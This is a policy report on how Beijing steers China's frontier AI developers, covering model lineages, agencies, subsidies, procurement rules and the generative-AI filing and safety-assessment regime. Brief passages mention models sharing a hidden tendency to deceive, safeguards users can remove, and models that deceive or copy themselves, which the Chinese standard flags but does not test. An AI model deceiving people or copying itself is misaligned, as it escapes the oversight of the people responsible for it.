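# Chinese state direction of frontier AI development and national champions

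## The question and the actors

Chinese and American companies train nearly all of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, traces Beijing's present AI policy to a 2017 development plan covering manufacturing, health care, transport, public administration and military uses. By April 2025, with Washington restricting sales of advanced chips to China, Xi Jinping was urging a national mobilisation to build "independent and controllable" hardware and software, according to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a study by the Berlin research institute MERICS.

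Private companies train most of China's leading models, but the state controls or influences much of what they depend on: capital, chips, electricity, and permission to offer services to the public and to take people and technology abroad. It could use those powers to concentrate frontier development in one or a few state-backed groups, or to support many developers at once. A frontier model here means a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time.

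The number of developers and the degree of state backing are separate matters. One private firm could drive out its rivals without any public money, and ten firms could each have a city government among their shareholders. A national champion is a firm that the state favours with money, orders, permissions or protection to serve national goals. A state can have several in the same industry, so we cannot infer the number of developers from the existence of a champion.

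### What counts as a frontier lineage

The unit to count is the frontier lineage, a succession of frontier models whose base models one developer trains with its own staff, code and computing power. A base model is the product of pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training turns it into an assistant, a coding tool or something else. Rented machines have to count as a developer's own computing power, because requiring developers to own their chips would exclude much of the field. Practitioners told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026) that frontier training still relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware, which Chinese developers access through partners abroad.

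On November 5, 2026, for example, the search company Baidu published the weights of a base model, which its *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes as pre-trained from scratch on 33.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Baidu released the model unfinished so that others could train it further. If a medical software firm fine-tuned the weights on clinical questions, it would create a derivative, which is a new branch of Baidu's lineage. If a hospital then offered the result as a public chatbot and completed the filing required of public generative AI services before launch, the official list would grow by one chatbot, but the number of lineages would stay the same. Baidu's own assistant version, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, also belongs to this lineage. It reached customers on November 11, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). A developer adds a lineage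 only if it does its own pre-training and keeps doing so near the frontier.

The answer depends heavily on what is counted. By Luong's figures, Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026, all traceable to one developer.

Model names can also mislead. Luong's table of Chinese laboratories lists DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, as built on Qwen and Meta's Llama. That is true of the small versions, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, but DeepSeek built the full R1 on its own base model, V3. MERICS notes that the Chinese start-ups Baichuan and 01.AI used Llama's architecture, but a firm can use a published architecture and still train its own weights.

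So independence is a matter of degree. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can link two lineages even when each has its own base model. *字节Seed*, the Chinese news site DoNews' running file on ByteDance's model team, includes an August 2026 report from unnamed sources that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, rejects distillation and accepts slower progress as a result. Staff moves and investments also connect the developers. Former DeepSeek researchers lead work at ByteDance and at the phone maker Xiaomi, and Alibaba has invested in five of the twelve laboratories in the database behind Tech Buzz China's *Forget the Leaderboard* (2026).

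The number of independent developers matters for AI risk because developers that share a base model, data or training methods can share its flaws. According to DoNews, ByteDance's researchers found that a memory-saving technique in DeepSeek's models makes their accuracy at retrieving facts from long texts swing periodically, by as much as 40 percentage points. Any service that runs those models is exposed to this flaw. Services could also share a hidden tendency to deceive, or a weakness that lets users remove safeguards, and a country that relied on one family of models would have no differently built model to fall back on. Having more independent developers makes a shared failure less likely but coordination harder. An agreement to test models before release, or to stop at some level of capability, would need more signatories and more inspection, and each signatory would have more rivals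 to fear. A single state-backed developer would be easier to find and bargain with, but it would have fewer competitors to expose its mistakes.

### The developers

Tech Buzz China divides the field by how a model reaches its users. The large platforms can put a model into apps that hundreds of millions of people already open every day. The younger firms have to build an audience, win business customers one at a time, or sell through another company's cloud. Five large companies matter most here:

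- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen. Its flagship of November 2026, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, and Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported that the company is not publishing them.
- ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin, builds the Seed models behind its chatbot Doubao. 杨 (2026), in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*, covered the launch of Seed 2.1 that June.
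- Tencent, the company behind WeChat, launched Hy4 on November 4, 2026, and Tencent (2026) promised open weights within days.
- Baidu makes ERNIE, now at version 5.5.
- Huawei, the maker of telecoms equipment and of China's leading AI chips, develops Pangu. The latest open version, openPangu-2.1-Pro, went live on its cloud on November 15, according to 每日经济新闻's *开源盘古模型openPangu-2.1-Pro正式上线华为云* (2026).

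The younger firms are better known abroad for their models than for anything else they do:

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer. Its current family is V4. The release list of DeepSeek (2026) shows V4-Pro leaving preview in August and a V4.1-Flash in September.
- Moonshot, in Beijing, makes Kimi. The latest version, K3.1 Pro, is the home rival that Alibaba chose for comparison with Qwen4-Max, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).
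- Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, is a spin-off of Tsinghua University. It makes the GLM models, which had reached GLM-5.3 by August 2026.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes the M series, at M2.5 in Luong's survey of March 2026. It raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong.
- StepFun, also in Shanghai, makes the Step models. Its founders came largely from Microsoft.

These firms score almost the same on some tests. *Tencent's Hy4 AI model beats rivals in coding tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that Tencent had 163 experts compare models blind on 203 engineering tasks, and that a preview of Hy4 scored 2.99 out of 4, against 2.94 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 2.92 for GLM-5.3. It is less clear which firms belong in the group. Tech Buzz China's list of ten active frontier laboratories leaves out Baidu and Huawei but includes Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan.

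Huawei has the strongest claim to be China's champion in AI chips, but it supplies computing power to its competitors in AI models. It trained openPangu-2.0-Pro on its own Ascend chips, yet the model has only 505 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as Qwen4-Max. 凤凰网科技's *余承东说到做到* (2026) reports the explanation given by Yu Chengdong, a Huawei executive, that much of the company's computing power goes to other Chinese firms and what it keeps for itself is limited.

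The remaining actors are two state-funded laboratories. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the science ministry and the city government helped to set up in 2018, produced some of China's earliest very large models, and researchers from that effort went on to lead Zhipu and Moonshot. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, founded in 2020, publishes the Intern models. Neither laboratory counts as a frontier lineage, despite its state funding. The Shanghai laboratory built its 2025 model, Intern-S1, on one of Alibaba's Qwen language models, so Intern-S1 belongs to Alibaba's lineage. MERICS credits laboratories of this kind with producing much of the country's top AI talent and many of its start-ups, which may well have added more to the number of developers than the laboratories' own models did.

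### Who in the state controls what

Several Chinese agencies share authority over AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, decides which generative AI services may open to the public. A firm can train a model without filing with the CAC, but it cannot lawfully offer a public chatbot without a filing, which includes a safety assessment. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, steers large investments and the location of data centres, and it houses the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates industry and telecoms, which gives it a role in setting technical standards and licensing data-centre operators. In 2020 it also backed Gitee, a Chinese alternative to the code-sharing site GitHub. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export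 controls on goods and technology, so a firm that wants to move restricted know-how abroad has to go through it.

Local governments control resources that affect a start-up sooner. Graylin and colleagues list office space, some computing power and telecoms resources, and access to city and provincial leaders, which founders often call the most valuable. Some cities also subsidize computing. MERICS found vouchers that covered 20 to 50 percent of the cost. Shenzhen, the most generous city, capped its vouchers at 500 million yuan a year for all firms combined. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half.

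The three state telecom carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, own the long-distance networks and many large data centres, and rent out cloud computing. This makes them suppliers to model developers. They also compete with those developers in a small way, since China Telecom trains its own model family, TeleChat.

Analysts disagree about how much the state directs AI development. MERICS concluded in 2025 that chips received the heaviest support, while model developers had a helpful environment and less direct aid. In 2026, Luong described "state-directed open AI" and pointed to subsidies for using models as well as for supplying them. The two accounts are compatible if the state acts mostly on the conditions in which developers work. But the MERICS study predates the state's stake in DeepSeek, so its account of a hands-off approach to models needs checking against later events.

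### Four ways to change the number

A state can keep firms out of a market by refusing a filing or setting conditions that only large firms can afford to meet. Barring foreign firms, however, increases the number of domestic ones. China quickly blocked the leading Western chatbots, and MERICS sees that protected market as one reason so many Chinese developers could get started.

The state can concentrate resources by steering chips, capital or public contracts towards a few firms until the others cannot keep up. Chip manufacturing already looks like this. MERICS estimates that Huawei had access to up to 70 percent of the capacity of SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker. Whether AI model development becomes similarly concentrated depends on where the finished chips go, and Yu's remark suggests that Huawei has been distributing them among other firms.

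Merging firms is the most direct way to create a national champion, and Beijing has often done this in industries it owns. In 2015 it combined the country's two big train makers, both state-owned, into one company. Private AI developers would be harder to combine, because the state would first have to persuade their owners or buy them out. The state can also block mergers. In 2021 the market regulator stopped Tencent from merging two game-streaming sites, Huya and Douyu.

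Local governments increase the number of firms when they keep weaker ones alive, and this can happen without any plan from Beijing. According to Graylin and colleagues, regional officials are responsible for jobs, the tax base, innovation and social stability. A city leader judged on those measures has good reason to rescue a local laboratory that investors would let close.

Market forces also change the number of frontier developers, so a fall in that number is hard to interpret. 01.AI gave up the frontier race and its model and infrastructure teams went to Alibaba, while Baichuan turned to health care. Graylin and colleagues observe that text chatbots earn little in China, and both moves fit an ordinary commercial shake-out. Attributing them to the state would require evidence of a refusal, an allocation, an order or a rescue.

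### How far to trust the evidence

Official documents are the best evidence of what the rules are. A published regulation shows who must apply to whom, and a public list of filings shows whose filings were accepted. Neither shows how officials use their discretion or which firms gave up before applying. Plans and speeches are even weaker evidence, since a target can remain in place for years without funding.

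Company registers and stock-exchange prospectuses can establish who holds shares and from what date. A state fund may hold its stake in a developer through several layers of partnerships, so researchers have to trace each shareholder back to its final owners, a method known as look-through ownership. Chinese registers are also incomplete. The registered particulars of a joint-stock company list the founding shareholders but need not include later investors, and they do not cover a parent company in the Cayman Islands. Even a complete list of shareholders would not reveal a side agreement that gives a small shareholder a veto.

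Press reports citing anonymous sources are often the only evidence of informal guidance, the instructions that officials give in meetings or calls without publishing a rule. Much of what is known about travel limits and chip purchases comes from these reports. The sources may be well placed, but they may also know only one ministry's view of an ongoing argument, or want to test a reaction. A later official act can confirm a report, but repetition of the same original story in several newspapers does not.

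Evidence of state direction can be hard to assess, as a case from July 2026 shows. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues in Shanghai that the government had not pressured them to stop publishing their weights. That same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, after meetings with large technology firms about limiting foreign access. Graylin and colleagues offer three explanations: the laboratories had not heard yet, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general end to open weights. The denials carry limited weight, because an executive speaking to American visitors has little to gain from describing government pressure. The press reports concerned a measure that was still under discussion and may never take effect.

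## How Beijing chooses and favours firms

A Chinese technology firm usually wins state favour in stages. The Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, first name a technology as a priority. Ministries then set up programmes that firms can apply for, and provinces and cities offer their own money, land and customers. Officials also tell firms in meetings what else they want. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) counts 18 policy instruments, from tax breaks to Party organisations inside companies. It finds that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government purchasing have levelled off or fallen since about 2022, as local governments ran short of money. Beijing now relies more on mandates, targeted credit and state investment funds, which gives firms a reason to present whatever they do as serving a national priority.

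According to the same study, state-owned enterprises keep the industries that need a lot of capital or affect security, such as energy, telecoms and defence, while private firms lead in fast-moving fields, including AI. Favouring an AI developer therefore mostly means steering a company the state does not own.

### The 2017 plan and the "national team"

In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's State Council aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It wanted a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The plan's principle that companies should choose the technical route is in tension with another that invokes the socialist system's ability to concentrate forces on major undertakings. The plan is clearer about national champions, with "a number of" world-leading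 AI firms expected by 2020.

The science ministry named the first national champions on November 15, 2017, at a meeting to begin carrying out the national AI development plan. *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, a bulletin from the American technology trade group USITO, reports that the ministry chose four firms to build "open innovation platforms", collections of data, software and tools for other developers to use. It assigned autonomous driving to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent, and intelligent voice to the speech-technology company iFlytek. The group became known as the "national team", a name used in the South China Morning Post's headline *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI 'national team'*.

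Each firm gained access that only the state could grant. DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) lists road space for Baidu's test vehicles, city infrastructure for Alibaba, public medical data for Tencent and the court system for iFlytek. In return, the firms had to do research, share data and open-source software, help smaller companies and report to the ministry every year. Applicants proposed their own fields, and a panel of experts judged them. The chosen firms had no monopoly on their fields, and many competed in one another's.

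The ministry added SenseTime, a maker of facial-recognition software, to the team in 2018 and ten more firms in August 2019, bringing the total to 15. The larger membership made the title less valuable to each firm. China Daily's *Top 10 open innovation platforms for next generation AI* (2019) lists Huawei, for basic software and hardware, and Xiaomi, for smart-home products, among the newcomers.

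The original four companies built products in their fields. Tencent screened patients in Shenzhen for diabetic eye disease, and iFlytek worked with the Shanghai courts on case-handling software. DigiChina judged that such platforms would probably have appeared without central planning. The selection was a poor forecast of who would lead in language models. The ministry had divided AI by application and gave the field closest to language models to iFlytek, which is not among today's leaders. Of the ten main developers listed earlier, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei had platforms, while ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun did not. Three of those six did not exist until 2023.

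Membership in the national AI team did not protect a firm from regulators. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen control over technology companies when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. From 2020 to 2022 they felt strong, and regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. In 2021 regulators also fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, less than four years after the science ministry had named it to the team.

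The platform idea returned in July 2025 with a state company in charge. China Daily's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025) reports the launch of AI Huanxin, an open-source platform that China Mobile leads under the guidance of the body that supervises central state enterprises. The platform brings state companies together with private "champions". This gives China Mobile a convening role, but members of a shared platform do not have to give up their own models.

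### Programmes that firms apply to join

The largest labelling schemes suit manufacturers better than AI labs. By late 2024 MIIT had named about 14,600 "Little Giants", small firms with a specialised technical skill. Nearly 90 percent of them are in manufacturing, according to DiPippo and colleagues. Firms with the title get credit, equity investment, tax incentives and priority in public purchasing. A second scheme, for "Single Champions", requires at least ten years' focus on one niche product and a top-three position in the world market, so a company that began training general-purpose models in 2023 cannot qualify.

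Beijing chooses some firms through open competitions known as "unveiling the list and appointing the commander" (揭榜挂帅), in which a ministry publishes a list of technical tasks and invites teams to tackle them. A 2025 notice from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知*, opens the competition to any enterprise or public institution registered in China. A lead applicant may have up to four partners and lead up to three projects. Provincial authorities nominate the projects, in principle up to 50 each, and central state enterprises can also nominate. If all 31 provincial-level governments on the mainland used their full quota, they would nominate 1,550 projects. Such rules spread recognition widely and give provincial officials an early say in who receives it.

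Commentators apply the word "champion" just as widely. In a February 2026 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Stefanie Kam writes that China's AI start-ups are increasingly cast as "national champions". She argues that a stock-market listing signals official confidence in a firm and makes it easier to sell to the government. Her examples of recent listings are Enflame, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren, all chip designers.

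### The whole-nation system and the current plans

Chinese officials call their method for such priorities the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制). The old system was the command structure behind the nuclear weapons and satellite programmes of the 1960s, in which ministries gave orders to institutes and factories. In the new one, the leadership still sets the goal, but companies do much of the work and are supposed to answer to the market as well. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, the state is responsible for building computing centres, funding AI research and competitions, and setting standards for evaluation and safety. Firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products, and the system does not fix how many firms take part.

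The "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council issued in August 2025, mainly promotes the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets a target for "intelligent terminals" and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Jamestown highlights its passages on foundation models for science and on companies that sell models and agents as services. A shorter passage on the models themselves supports research on basic theory, new model architectures, more efficient training and better evaluation, and endorses exploring several technical routes. The policy names no preferred developer. Jamestown interprets it as making artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) a national goal, but analysts disagree about whether Beijing is centrally pushing for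 this.

After a meeting in June 2025, MIIT told its officials to "coordinate the layout" of general-purpose and industry-specific models, a common phrase in Chinese planning for avoiding duplication. This suggests that the ministry did not want every industry or region to build a general-purpose model, but it set no limit on the number.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, ranks hardware above general-purpose language models. DiPippo and colleagues report that it calls for "extraordinary measures" on core technologies, including integrated circuits, and names ten new industries for priority cultivation. These include chips, "embodied intelligence" (AI in robots and other machines), batteries, large aircraft and brain-computer interfaces. General-purpose language models are not a separate category on the list. The Party's October 2025 recommendations for the plan support them indirectly,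 by calling for a better supply of computing power, algorithms and data and for full implementation of AI Plus. Beijing treats models as an input to the whole economy, so it has more reason to want them cheap and plentiful than to want one firm to own the best.

### Why chips receive the most

The money follows the same order. The national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, supports the lead that MERICS found for chips. It had 139 billion yuan in its first phase, which began in 2014, 204 billion in its second and 340 billion in its third, which began in 2024, for a total of 683 billion. The third phase alone is 680 times Shenzhen's yearly cap on computing vouchers, the main direct help for model developers. This ratio exaggerates the gap because the fund spreads its money over many years, but the difference is still very large.

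Engineers write and train models in software frameworks, the layer between chips and models. For these, the state has relied on large companies, chiefly Baidu with PaddlePaddle and Huawei with MindSpore. Most Chinese developers still prefer the American frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow, which are free and hard for Washington to withhold.

MERICS explains the ranking by which inputs foreigners can cut off. The United States can stop selling advanced chips, and replacing them takes factories that few private investors would finance. Model developers could start from published research and open code, so they needed less public money to start and the state had less need to choose among them.

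Other researchers see a larger role for the state in model development. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* concluded in December 2025 that government support had played a substantial role in the growth of Chinese open-weight models, but that this support was not guaranteed to last. Chan, Smith and colleagues, in *China's evolving industrial policy for AI*, include research funding, talent programmes and subsidised computing among the tools that reach developers. Such support lowers costs for many firms at once, so it can be substantial without creating a national champion.

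### How DeepSeek won recognition

DeepSeek became a national favourite after it had succeeded. MERICS cites it as an example of a private company that took off with few state connections. On January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, joined a small group of experts and business people whom Premier Li Qiang had invited to comment on the government's draft annual report. On February 17, Liang attended Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs in Beijing, along with Alibaba's Jack Ma, Tencent's Pony Ma and Huawei's Ren Zhengfei. Investors take such invitations seriously. Baidu's shares fell sharply that day after its founder, Robin Li, did not appear in footage of the meeting.

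Officials and state companies then rushed to use the model. All three state telecom carriers put DeepSeek on their clouds in February 2025, and Futian district in Shenzhen introduced 70 "digital employees" that ran on it. In Singer and Sheehan's view, the success of Chinese developers surprised the country's leaders, who urged local governments to deploy AI faster. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek's Breakout Rewrites U.S.-China AI Race* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's commercial rivals Tencent and Alibaba quickly added its models to their cloud services while speeding up work on their own.

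This wave of adoption brought DeepSeek more prestige than income. It had published R1's weights under a licence that allows anyone to use them commercially, so a city could run the model on its own machines without paying DeepSeek. Much of the business went to companies that sell or rent computers. MERICS describes a market for "all-in-one" machines with DeepSeek's models already installed. It also describes a February 2025 test of 18 Chinese platforms that offered R1. Most were slow or cut their answers short, and the best Chinese performer was the cloud service of ByteDance, DeepSeek's direct competitor. A procurement contract for a closed model would have strengthened its developer much more.

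Favour also seems to have brought obligations. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, from unnamed sources, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. According to the newspaper, the training runs kept failing even with Huawei engineers on site, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's to run the finished model. No published order confirms the pressure, but the technical account is more plausible because MERICS had already noted that DeepSeek considered the 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, inadequate for training. If the report is right, officials delayed DeepSeek's next model by asking the company to help build up China's chip industry.

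The state can guide firms in this way without owning shares in them. DiPippo and colleagues cite a survey in which half of China's private firms had a Party organisation by 2018. Developers also depend on officials for filings, chip permits, electricity and land, so a request from any of these officials is hard to refuse. Outsiders seldom learn of such requests.

### Buying models for government

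In October 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the NDRC jointly issued Beijing's main instructions on public AI contracts, the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*. The guidelines recommend no provider and give no method for choosing one, although public contracts would be the simplest way to favour a particular firm.

The guidelines set different rules for general and specialised tasks. For general tasks, such as answering the public's questions or drafting documents, departments should use only market-tested products that have completed a filing with the internet regulators. For specialised tasks, such as supporting law enforcement or predicting market risks, they may train a narrower model on expert knowledge and their own data. The first rule favours established developers over newcomers. It also discourages cities from commissioning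 their own general-purpose models, which would have no market record.

The guidelines also centralise deployment. Provinces may set up computing power and models for the levels of government below them. Prefectures, the next level down, follow the province's requirements, and counties should in principle use what the higher level already has instead of building their own. The CAC and the NDRC want a system built once and reused by many departments, to avoid waste and what they call "model silos".

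This changes the market even though the guidelines name no company. China has more than 2,800 county-level governments and only 31 provincial-level ones on the mainland, so a few dozen large decisions could replace thousands of small ones. A supplier that wins a province gains every county in it, and the losers may not get another chance for years. The business would go to two or three firms if provinces copied one another, but it would support a dozen if each province preferred a company that has offices and pays taxes there. The guidelines allow either outcome, though they give provinces one reason to keep several suppliers by listing cross-checking answers between models as a safeguard against errors.

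### Rival cities

The preference for home firms is strong, and Xi Jinping has complained about its results. At a conference on urban policy in July 2025, he said officials proposing projects always named the same things: artificial intelligence, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be doing so?" he asked. He was criticising copied investment in general and did not mention model developers, but he listed AI first, a few months after calling for a nationwide effort in the field.

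Local officials have reasons to continue as before. DiPippo and colleagues find that economic growth still counts most in their promotions, despite Xi's attempts to add other measures, and that targets for new high-technology industries may encourage more duplication. The provincial and city offices that carry out industrial policy answer mainly to their own local governments.

Wuhan is an example of extensive support for AI by a single city. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a programme that one of the city's development zones began in 2021 with Huawei and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The city's AI computing centre quadrupled its capacity by September 2024. It hosts a local model, Zidong Taichu, whose third version has a claimed 100 billion parameters. A second institute, under Peking University, is building a simulator of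 society that it hopes will offer another path to general intelligence. By late 2024 Wuhan counted more than 1,000 AI companies. But Zidong Taichu has not become one of the country's leading general-purpose models, so the city's effort has added users and applications but no new line of frontier models.

Other places bid for companies more directly. A competition in Anhui province drew more than 300 teams and offered some winners subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up there, according to Jamestown. Hangzhou offered start-ups money and other incentives, and MERICS credits the city with six prominent ones, including DeepSeek. Such efforts help explain how many models and companies China has. *China's AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) cites state-backed media reports of 1,500 large models and more than 5,000 AI companies by July 2025. The model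 count is a count of releases, and one developer can make dozens.

Beijing is campaigning for a "unified national market", with common rules on purchasing, subsidies and competition in every province. The new five-year plan makes this a core objective. If the campaign succeeds, weaker developers will lose some of the local protection that keeps them in business, and the number of firms could fall without Beijing ordering mergers. Enforcement is difficult because the officials who review whether local subsidies are fair still work for local governments. DiPippo and colleagues think serious enforcement would require putting these officials under central control.

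### Two precedents

China has seen subsidised local firms compete before, in electric cars. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated government support at $230.9 billion between 2009 and 2023. Most of that lowered prices for buyers through rebates and tax exemptions, so customers' choices strongly influenced which makers benefited. Cities also backed their own manufacturers. Bloomberg counted about 500 registered makers in 2019 and around 100 in 2023. Falling subsidies and price wars caused most of the decline, and several large companies survived. In 2025, the consultancy AlixPartners expected only 15 of the 129 brands then on sale to be financially viable by 2030.

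In high-speed rail, by contrast, the government merged competing firms. In 2000 it had split a single state-owned manufacturer into two, China North and China South, to create competition. By 2014 they had combined revenues of about 224 billion yuan, but they were undercutting each other in bids for foreign contracts. In 2015 the government merged them into CRRC, the world's largest maker of trains. DiPippo and colleagues describe similar mergers in shipping, steel, power and rare earths, as the number of central state enterprises fell from 117 in 2012 to 97 in 2022, before later additions brought the total back to 100.

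AI development has more in common with electric cars. Most of the entrants are private, cities compete to host them, and many different customers decide what to buy. State help for AI users, like the rebates for car buyers, goes to whichever company the user chooses. The comparison weakens where models are free, because a failing developer can stop training its own and build on a competitor's published weights, as 01.AI did with DeepSeek's. A failing carmaker has no equivalent option. A city can also keep a small car factory going for years on modest sales, whereas a laboratory that misses one or two rounds of expensive training is no longer at the frontier, even if the company survives. A shake-out among frontier developers could therefore be faster than the one in cars, and local rescues would do less to prevent it.

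AI resembles rail in its concerns about scarcity and security. Advanced chips are in short supply, and several developers spend them on training similar models, a duplication that planners dislike. But the state owned both train makers and controlled their main customer, the national railway. It doesn't own Alibaba, ByteDance or DeepSeek, or control their main customers. Train technology had also largely settled by 2015, so merging the train makers sacrificed little experimentation. In AI, the State Council has endorsed exploring several technical routes, and DeepSeek, whose success in 2025 was a surprise, grew out of a hedge fund without being chosen by any ministry.

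## The filing system for generative AI services

Beijing could easily use the CAC's filing requirement for public chatbots to keep the number of AI developers small, but so far the CAC has let more services through each year. Its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts the total at 1,245 by October 31, 2026. Very few of those services come from companies that train frontier models.

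### From trained model to public chatbot

The rules come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Seven agencies, including the CAC, the NDRC, MIIT and the police ministry, issued them on July 10, 2023, only three months after the CAC published a draft, as the law firm Han Kun noted in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). The measures took effect on August 15, 2023, and remain interim. On July 31, 2026, the NDRC said it would speed up work on a full AI law, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

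The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, regardless of the model's size or abilities. A Beijing start-up that has trained a general-purpose model would have to file before offering it as a public chatbot there, but its own engineers could use the model without a filing, and so could a university that studies it. The company could also serve only customers abroad without filing, although sending the model itself out of the country may bring it under export controls. *China's AI Landscape*, a study by Qian for the newsletter ChinaTalk, also lists military research and systems built for a single company as outside the filing system.

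Training a model requires no filing, so a laboratory could build the most capable model in the country and use it internally for a year, to write code or train its successor, without telling the CAC about it. The filing system regulates what the public can see and do with AI. Officials who wanted to control frontier training would have to do so through access to chips, money or data centres.

Once the start-up decides to launch, Article 17 of the measures requires a safety assessment and an algorithm filing if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase predates chatbots and originally suited forums and social media, but it clearly covers a program that answers millions of people's questions on any subject.

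The algorithm filing is the older and lighter of the two procedures. It began in 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. The start-up describes online what its algorithm does and submits its own assessment of the risks. The rules give the regulator 30 working days to decide once the papers are complete. A separate filing for the generative AI service follows. Lawyers call the combination "dual filing" (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). According to their *China Trends and Developments*, a company has to disclose how it manages risk, protects data, keeps records, moderates content and provides for human oversight. It also has to disclose its technical documentation and its tests of accuracy and security.

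The start-up submits this second file to its provincial cyberspace office or, in Beijing, to the city's office. The file contains the safety assessment, the user agreement, the instructions for the people who labelled the training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Local officials check the papers and test the model. If they are satisfied, they pass the file to the central CAC, which does its own review and makes the decision.

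A successful applicant receives a number, and the CAC adds the service to its public list. The company must then show the model's name and number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. It must also label AI-generated content and handle complaints. If it finds the model producing illegal material, it must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works.

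AI that imitates a human companion is also subject to separate rules, which took effect on July 15, 2026. The rules forbid companies from designing such products to replace real social contact or make users dependent. Yin and colleagues report that companion services must undergo a further security assessment once they reach thresholds such as one million registered users. The filings of September and October included one companion service.

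### What the safety assessment tests

The assessment followed TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, until a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on November 1, 2025. The new standard largely keeps the same tests. It is formally voluntary, but companies have little reason to ignore it because examiners use it.

Both documents list 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the political system, separatism and damage to the country's image. Nine risks concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern personal rights such as privacy. The last two concern wrong or unreliable answers in services where accuracy matters most, such as medical advice.

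The first checks apply to training data. Before collecting text from a source, the developer must sample it and exclude the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is unlawful or harmful. After collection, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 percent must pass. Software then checks at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98 percent of what it checks must pass.

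The developer also writes three banks of questions and tests the model on samples from each:

| What the questions test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are safe, across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers what it should | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

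The last test exists because a model could easily pass the previous one by refusing to discuss politics at all. Its questions cover China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, as well as ordinary subjects such as health and age. A model fails if it declines to answer more than 15 of 300 questions.

These requirements are modest for a company that can afford to pre-train a large model. At the minimum sample sizes, a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The officials' own testing may be harder to pass, because the developer cannot see those questions in advance.

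The tests also concentrate on a model's output to the public. Under TC260-003, developers should pay attention to longer-term risks, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but the standard sets no question bank or pass mark for these. A filing number is therefore weak evidence that a frontier model is safe in the sense most AI safety researchers mean.

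### Filing and registration

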